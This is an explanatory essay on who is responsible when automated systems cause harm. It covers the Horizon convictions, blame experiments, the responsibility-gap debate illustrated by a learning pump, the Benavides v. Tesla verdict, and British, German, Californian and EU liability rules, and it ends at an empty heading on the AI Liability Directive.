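The harm in the British Post Office scandal began when people trusted computer records over a person's account of events. There was no physical accident. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company now called Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran many branches were answerable for losses under their contracts, and the Post Office demanded that they repay the supposed shortfalls. It also prosecuted hundreds of them. Its cases and those brought by other prosecutors led to more than 900 convictions for theft, false accounting and similar offences.

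Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her defence argued that Horizon, the branch's accounting software, might be at fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could have proved it. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

A legal presumption made such cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was a burden in routine cases. Courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This is reasonable for a simple device whose faults are easy to notice, but when the computer is a large accounting network, defendants have to produce evidence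 about software they cannot inspect.

In a civil case brought by sub-postmasters, the High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions. The presumption has been slower to change. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it without requiring special proof for everyday items such as text messages and photographs.

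Horizon fits Elish's description of a technology that people treat as faultless while blaming its user. But the sub-postmasters were worse off than the operators she describes, who had at least been involved in a real accident. Many sub-postmasters were convicted of stealing money that had never gone missing. The Post Office's conduct also went well beyond structural bias, because the Court of Appeal found that it had failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's problems to the people it was prosecuting.

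### Experiments on blame

Famous cases cannot show whether people generally blame operators too much, because writers choose cases in which the blame was unjust. Experiments avoid this problem by asking people to judge the same accident with one detail changed at a time.

In 2020 Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues published *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. The researchers varied which drivers made mistakes and asked how much blame each driver deserved.

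When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that erred. When both made mistakes, as in Vasquez's case, participants blamed the machine less, and the human's error seemed to partly excuse it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

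A 2022 study by Niek Beckers, Luciano Siebert and colleagues supports Elish more directly. Participants judged crashes in which a partly automated car failed and the driver had to take over at once. They recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver primarily responsible. People may therefore understand the takeover problem but give it little weight when they assign blame.

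Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared an automated car with a human driver who made the same mistake in an ordinary car. Participants blamed the automated car more, even in situations that were harder for a machine than for a person.

These results are compatible, because in the second comparison no human shares control with the machine. People seem to hold a machine to a high standard when it drives alone and a lower one when a negligent human was supervising it. If so, a company can reduce the blame its product gets by keeping a person in the driver's seat, whether or not that person makes the car safer. However, all three studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, and a jury that spends weeks on the evidence may judge differently.

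Blaming the machine can also protect a company. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that organisations that blame a failure on an AI system's "autonomous" behaviour draw attention away from the people who set its goals and gave it permission to act. The essay has no measurements, but it identifies a weakness in many blame experiments, where a participant who blames "the car" may mean its software, its manufacturer or both.

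### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. He then asked everyone to estimate how likely each outcome had seemed beforehand. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

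In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought the risk too small to justify it. Another group learned that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed. Most of that group judged the city negligent, though they had the same information about the risk as the first group. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

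Hindsight bias is especially likely when people judge accidents involving automation. An investigator at Three Mile Island knows that the jammed valve mattered and can ignore the other alarms, but the operators had to pick out that problem from among all the alarms. Anyone who reads about the 737 MAX today knows that MCAS was the problem, but the crew in the first crash had never heard of it.

Hindsight affects judgments of companies as well as operators, so it cannot alone explain why operators are so often blamed. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time, which is easier to believe now than it was in 2017, before the crash. The operator's closeness to the harm probably matters more, because it is easier to imagine Vasquez looking up than a different safety department.

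A fairer method is to judge people by what they knew, or should have known, before the accident. The operators at Three Mile Island then deserve relatively little blame, because their decision made sense given what the instruments showed. Vasquez deserves more, because she knew that the car could fail and that Uber had banned phones. So do Boeing, whose own test pilot had reacted too slowly, and Uber, which kept finding drivers on their phones.

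Even then, luck affects how severely people are punished. Uber retrained nine of the 18 drivers it caught and dismissed the other nine. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, during her first circuit of the route that night. No one was crossing then, and nobody at Uber noticed.

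## Can a machine cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

In the Uber crash, the 737 MAX crashes and the Horizon convictions, people did things wrong, and the difficulty was dividing the blame fairly. Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can create a responsibility gap by causing harm even when everyone involved has acted well.

In an invented case, a hospital has a pump that gives painkillers after surgery and learns from patients' pulse, breathing and movements how much to give. The manufacturer issues an update that passes all of the manufacturer's and the hospital's tests. Over the next month, the pump learns to give restless patients a little more, because on this ward restlessness usually means pain. One night a man is restless because of a rare reaction to the drug, and the pump gives him a dose that stops his breathing. The dose is within the limits his doctors set,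 and the nurse has checked on him on schedule.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made it about weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
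2. The people who make and use a learning machine may have neither the control nor the knowledge.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias explains the first premise with the example of an instruction manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives users control over it and makes them responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

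This arrangement fails if neither party can know what the machine will do. An engineer can find and correct a faulty line in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers and has no such line. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use will also make some mistakes. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

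An expert cannot always check every decision either. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check its work.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander would mean punishing someone for a choice they did not make, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so he concludes instead that morality and law must address the gap in responsibility.

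The pump case seems to fit the argument. The engineers did not write the rule about restless patients, the medical director who approved the update could not have known about it, and the nurse saw no sign of trouble.

But not every accident without a culprit leaves a responsibility gap. If a Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich suggests that there is a gap only if a person who did what the machine did would have been responsible. The pump case meets this condition, because a nurse who raised the dose without finding out why the patient was restless would have been responsible.

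### Was it wrong to use the pump at all?

One objection to the second premise is that people can be at fault for using something unpredictable. According to *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a summary of research on how people assign blame, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The hospital tested the pump as it was on the day of the update, but knew that the pump would keep learning. Perhaps the hospital should have repeated the tests every week, or required a nurse to approve any unusual increase in a dose.

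This objection settles many cases. For instance, Uber could not have escaped blame by pointing out that nobody had predicted how its software would label Elaine Herzberg.

Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that using an unpredictable machine is sometimes justified. Suppose ordinary pumps kill four patients in every 100,000 and learning pumps kill one. A hospital that switched to learning pumps and took every sensible precaution would be doing the right thing, but a patient could still die. Matthias notes that a good average does not rule out a particular error, so it does not settle who is responsible when one occurs. The objection therefore limits the gap to cases in which everyone took reasonable care, which are probably much rarer than Matthias's account suggests.

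### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich agrees that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have enough of it. He defines commanders as controlling an outcome if it would reliably happen when they gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region therefore controls whether people there face a risk of being bombed, though not whether the weapon bombs a particular target. He compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible, even though the machine selected the victim.

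Employers are in a similar position when they answer for their staff. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes Sven Nyholm's view that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they are for other people they supervise and direct. On this view, the medical director exposed patients to the pump's risks and has to explain why.

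Sparrow anticipated part of this objection. He grants that if an autonomous weapon were merely unpredictable, using it would be like firing artillery that sometimes misses, and the commander would be responsible. But he thinks a weapon that acts for reasons of its own is more like a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but too immature to bear full responsibility. This reply depends on what it means for a machine to make its own choices, which Sparrow admits is somewhat mysterious, but the pump seems much closer to the artillery than to the child soldier.

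A stronger reply is that Himmelreich's argument does not establish blame. The killer meant to kill someone, whereas the medical director meant to relieve pain. The pump case is closer to another of Himmelreich's examples, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk but may have done nothing blameworthy, and the same could be true of the medical director.

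### Could the machine be to blame?

People who reject the third premise mostly have future machines in mind. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots can be blameworthy for what they do. Christian List, whose work Danaher also describes, compares some AI systems to organised groups, which can be responsible as groups for what they do.

Sparrow replies that an offender can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy. If a robot could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war to spare soldiers would have little point. The comparison with groups avoids this problem only if a group can be responsible without suffering. On either view, taking the pump off the ward would protect other patients but would not punish the pump.

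### Is it a mistake to look for a culprit?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a person, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. Tigard also believes that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Besides blaming one another, people demand explanations, correct bad behaviour and withdraw their trust, and the hospital could do something similar by retraining the pump or restricting its use.

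Tigard is right that anger at the pump would be misplaced, but the patient's family may want something that retraining the pump cannot provide. Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) that people who suffer harm have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in receiving one. If nobody owes them one, the death becomes a matter for an insurance company, like damage to an object. The family could have this interest even if nobody had done anything wrong.

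### Four different gaps

It is easier to compare these positions after separating the kinds of responsibility that might be missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) identify four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened to the people affected | The nurse cannot tell the family why the pump raised the dose |
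| Public accountability | An institution that can justify its decisions to the public | The hospital cannot show an inquiry how the pump sets doses |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duties to prevent harm | The manufacturer and the hospital each assume that the other is checking what the pump learns |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with the first gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that this gap does not exist but that gaps in accountability and active responsibility do. The hospital can address those gaps before anyone is hurt, for example by recording the readings behind each dose and appointing a pharmacist to review what the pump has learned. If it had neglected such precautions, that might be a fault, and someone would be to blame after all.

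### The problem of many hands

A responsibility gap differs from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which several people each contribute a little to a bad result, so it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole.

Suppose an engineer had skipped one unusual test of the pump, the medical director had only skimmed the test report, and the nurse had turned down an alarm that sounded too often. None of these lapses alone would have killed the patient. Each person would be slightly at fault, and a good investigation could show how. In the original case, even a perfect investigation would find no fault. Better records and clearer duties would therefore help assign blame only in the second version.

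It can be hard to tell at first whether an accident involves a gap in responsibility or ordinary carelessness. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex. An organisation that wants to avoid blame also has a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen an accident, even when several people were careless. It would be unwise to accept that there is a gap before someone has looked for ordinary mistakes.

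In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation even though he does not deserve blame. He concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, however careful they were.

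Having more people involved in an accident does not excuse any of them. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it.

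By this standard, the pump's engineers and testers, the medical director and perhaps the nurse all owe the family an answer. Kiener recognises that it may be impossible to hold everyone answerable and unfair to single out a few. Some philosophers also reject his starting point. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so the lorry driver would not be answerable. Kiener replies that if a fair system made people answer for harm, it is unclear why anyone would also need to blame those who were not at fault. This reply is convincing for the original pump case. In the version with three careless people, the family could reasonably want blame as well as answers, and Kiener allows for blame when an inquiry finds fault.

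### Meaningful human control

A hospital could try to prevent a gap from opening by keeping the pump under what philosophers call meaningful human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for this:

- Tracking: the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the situation.
- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects.

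Neither condition requires someone to watch the machine all the time. If the pump didn't respond to an important symptom and nobody understood how it worked, it would fail both conditions even if a nurse approved every dose.

The fatal dose looks like a failure of tracking. Any doctor would see a reaction to the drug as a decisive reason not to give more of it, but the pump treated the patient's restlessness as a sign of pain. Whether the hospital met the tracing condition depends on whether the medical director, or someone else, understood that the pump could learn a misleading pattern after passing its tests.

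These conditions are useful for designing a system but less useful for assigning blame after an unanticipated failure. A pump might respond to the right reasons in thousands of cases but fail to do so in one that nobody had imagined. If the pump is still reliable enough to count as tracking those reasons, the hospital can meet both conditions and a patient can still die without anyone being at fault. If it isn't, the standard may be too strict for any learning machine to meet.

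Meeting the conditions may also do little to protect staff from blame. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, leading to the patient's death. The 260 participants in the first experiment held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions or could only step in when necessary, but much less responsible when the system acted without human involvement.

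The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants put more blame on the hospital's board and its IT staff, but the nurse's share did not measurably change. The effect was fairly small, explaining roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings. A nurse could therefore still become a moral crumple zone, taking blame for a machine that others had designed badly.

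### Taking responsibility without fault

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior commander could close any responsibility gap by volunteering in advance to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. They called this a "blank check" and wanted to make it a condition of the job. The commander could then be blamed and punished even without having done anything wrong. They compared this to a patient accepting some of the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

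In his 2022 paper, Kiener objects that people cannot make themselves blameworthy just by saying so. If the commander is at fault, blame is appropriate without a promise to accept it, and if the commander is not at fault, the promise does not make blame appropriate.

Kiener proposes instead that people take on a duty to answer for the harm. He compares this to making a promise, which also creates a new duty. The pump's medical director could tell the family, "I will answer for this", and would then owe them an explanation, an apology and an effort to prevent another death. The family could insist on these things or release the director from the duty. Only someone involved in developing or using the machine can take on this duty. A stranger's offer to do so might insult the family and draw attention away from the people they wanted to hear from.

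People can take responsibility in this way before or after the harm. If nobody does so beforehand, the family has to rely on someone's goodwill, although Kiener thinks that volunteering is sometimes a moral duty, especially when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it meaningfully. The hospital could remove some of the uncertainty by making taking responsibility a condition of the medical director's job, which would be much less harsh than punishing a director who had done nothing wrong. The hospital should still choose someone with the authority to withdraw the pump, because a nurse could apologise to the family but might not be able to protect the next patient.

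In a 2022 paper, Kiener assumed that there was a responsibility gap and argued that someone could fill it by volunteering. In a 2024 paper, he thought that many people were already answerable, so a volunteer might only settle whom to ask first. Either way, volunteering gives the family an answer but does not give them anyone to blame.

### Are some gaps worth having?

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap in tragic choices, where someone has to sacrifice one important moral duty to fulfil another. For instance, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may make a defensible choice and still feel guilty for years.

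He describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Leaving it to another person only moves the burden. A machine could reduce it, but only if people accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

The fatal dose is a poor example because it was a mistake rather than a choice between two duties. A better example is a pump treating a dying patient whose pain can be relieved only by a dose that might shorten his life. A nurse who gave that dose by hand might wonder for years whether it killed him. If the pump set the dose, the nurse might feel less guilt.

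However, someone still has to decide how the pump should weigh pain relief against the risk of death. That choice is also tragic, and it affects many more patients than one nurse's choices could. Danaher acknowledges that some designs increase the moral burden of tragic choices, and he does not claim that machines should always make them. His argument is most persuasive when the hospital has debated the rule openly and the gap relieves only the staff who carry it out, but it would be a poor excuse for a hospital that had never discussed the rule.

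## Who pays when a car or other automated product causes harm?

The family of the patient who died because of the learning pump might never find anyone who deserved blame, but they could still receive compensation. Civil courts decide who should bear the cost of a loss, and they can sometimes order a company to pay even if it was careful. The rules differ between countries, but most injury claims rest on carelessness, a product defect, or an employer's responsibility for its staff.

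### Three claims from one accident

Suppose a courier is driving a delivery van with automatic steering and braking switched on. The van doesn't brake for a cyclist, and the courier, who is reading the next address, looks up too late. The injured cyclist could bring three claims:

| Claim | Against | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The courier | The courier owed the cyclist a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable driver would, and so caused the injury |
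| Employer's liability for staff | The delivery company | The courier was negligent while doing the company's work |
| Strict product liability | The van's maker | The van was defective, and the defect caused the injury |

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm caused by an employee's wrongdoing, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The delivery company has to pay even if it trained and supervised the courier well. But it is liable on this basis only if the courier was an employee and did something wrong. The rule usually doesn't cover self-employed couriers. It doesn't cover the van's software either, because the law does not treat a machine as an employee. If the courier had been watching the road and had no time to react, the cyclist would have no claim against the company on this basis.

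Remote assistance reintroduces human error. If the Waymo car in Austin had hit a child after a remote agent wrongly answered "No", the child's family could have argued that the agent was negligent and that the agent's employer should pay.

Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The product must still be defective, so the maker does not pay for every accident. US courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Claims about automated driving mostly concern design or warnings, since every van with the same software has the same flaw. In many states, the cyclist would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. If the maker replied that the alternative cost too much or caused too many false alarms, the court would weigh much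 the same evidence as in a negligence case.

### Why a defect is hard to prove

An engineer can examine a snapped brake cable, but when an automated van fails to recognise a cyclist, the failure may leave no physical trace. The explanation is in the van's logs, which record what the cameras detected, how the software classified it and what commands followed. The maker chose what to record and may have the only tools that can read the logs. According to Chambers, claims have long failed because makers know more about their own products, especially when the technology is sophisticated. Federal investigators could reconstruct how Uber's car classified Elaine Herzberg from moment to moment, but an injured cyclist doesn't have their investigative powers.

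Software also changes after an accident. By the time of a trial, the maker may have updated the van 20 times, so testing it would show how a different version behaves. The cyclist needs the old version, with its settings from the day of the accident. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use a later update that fixed the problem to prove a defect, because allowing this could discourage companies from making repairs. A machine that learns in use is even harder to examine. To reproduce the fatal dose, an expert would need a record of everything the pump had learned on that ward.

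A $60,000 claim with a 50% chance of success is worth $30,000 on average. A lawyer who would have to spend $40,000 on software experts to pursue it will probably turn it down, even though the product is as likely as not to be defective. The claims that reach court therefore tend to involve deaths or very serious injuries.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

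Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to supervise it the whole time. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of his speed. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. McGee had already settled with the victims, so the trial concerned only Tesla's share of responsibility.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about what it could do. They did not need to show that he had driven well. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. The lawyers also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for.

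The case also shows how much a claim can depend on the manufacturer's logs. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash. An expert for the victims then recovered the data from the car's own computer, a search few claimants could pay for. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

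In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts that Tesla must pay, from which the full losses follow:

| | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss, as the jury valued it | About $59 million | $70 million | About $129 million |
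| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla does not owe McGee's 67%. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish a defendant and deter others, make up more than four-fifths of the total here.

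The verdict matters because the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver, McGee, was obviously careless. It held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, so the verdict hardly excuses drivers who stop watching the road. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, whereas a civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the responsibility.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. In November, Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and the appeal is still pending. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect. The victims reply that the jury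 heard enough evidence of both a defect and a misled driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

The court could also uphold the finding against Tesla but reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the judges to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If "compensation" means Tesla's own $42.6 million share, the limit is about $128 million and Tesla's total bill falls to about $170 million. If it means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, which is too high to change the bill.

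### Britain, Germany and California

More than seven years after the crash in Key Largo, the case is still in the courts. Some governments have tried to avoid such disputes by deciding in advance who is legally responsible when an automated car causes harm.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a human watching. The person in the driving seat while such a car drives itself, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

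The company behind the technology, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes over responsibility for how the car drives. It must have the money and competence to keep the car safe, and must give regulators the information they need. Regulators can withdraw its authorisation, fine it or order it to correct a problem. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime.

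The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take over. The user's immunity ends when they take control or the period runs out. The takeover experiments showed that drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand what is happening on the road, so a short period would make them answerable for a situation they had not yet grasped.

A separate British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. An injured cyclist would have to show that the car was driving itself and caused the injury, but not that its software was defective. An injured user of the car can claim too, although the insurer may refuse to pay an owner who failed to install an update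 they knew was critical to safety. These rules would not help the cyclist in the van example, because a van that needs constant supervision does not count as driving itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany needed fewer changes because it has long held a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, strictly liable. If a car injures someone while in operation, the keeper has to pay whether a person or a computer was driving, unless an extraordinary outside event caused the accident. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

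In 2017 Germany allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while a Level 3 system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over at once when the car prompts them to, or when it is obvious that they should. The car must record when it gives these prompts and when control passes between driver and system, so that disputes do not depend on memory. A 2021 law allowed driverless cars in approved areas under a human "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch a car off or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

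German law caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, double the usual limit. This liability does not normally cover the person operating the car, who would have to make a different claim, perhaps against the maker.

California's new procedure deals with traffic violations rather than compensation. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send its manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming. The notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", according to the official explanation quoted in the Miami Herald.

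A notice carries no fine, according to Wheelfront, but the company must report the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the violation is serious. A company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Critics wanted fines, but a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company of Waymo's size. Losing access to the state's freeways, as Waymo did in November, matters far more. A notice doesn't compensate an injured person, who still has to bring a claim.

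### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but a correction in May changed it). A car already on the market by then stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years.

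The Directive lists software as a product, which settles a long argument. This includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, but not free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Companies cannot claim, and nobody can claim for property used only for work or for data used for work.

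The Directive still requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but it makes this much easier. If the delivery van were a new model in the EU, the cyclist's claim against its maker would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a witness who saw that the van did not slow down.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, including logs, while protecting its trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
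3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the van was defective. It does the same if the cyclist shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury, or that the van broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries.
4. Once the cyclist has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.
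6. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fifth step matters most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true. Where claimants only have to show that a fact is more likely true than not, the step may make little difference.

Makers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under their control. A maker that can send updates to a car generally still has that control.

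These rules would probably help the pump patient's family. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the Directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The pump's maker could still use the "development risk" defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than proving that its own tests were reasonable. Most countries with published plans are keeping the defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), but Finland's draft law omits it.

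Unlike Florida law, the Directive also requires a manufacturer to compensate the victim in full even if someone else's carelessness contributed to the accident. Given the Benavides jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole loss rather than a third of it, and would have had to pursue McGee for his share. But it would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages under the Directive, and European courts usually award far less than $129 million for such losses.

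### Which countries are ready?

All 27 member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least five have adopted laws to do so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia among them. Germany published its law on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament passed one two days later, according to Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*.

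Others will be late. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by then, though its government has indicated that it will meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

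In a country that is late in passing its new law, the cyclist would have to rely on the old one, because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Judges should interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ in places. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a supplier of the van's software. An independent expert can assess whether source code or training data needs protection, and the opposing side's lawyers can see the material without showing it to their client. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty, but the Directive may not permit this.

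Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent yet. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products under the country's strict liability rules. The consultation closes in January, and the final report is due in late 2027.

### The AI Liability Directive

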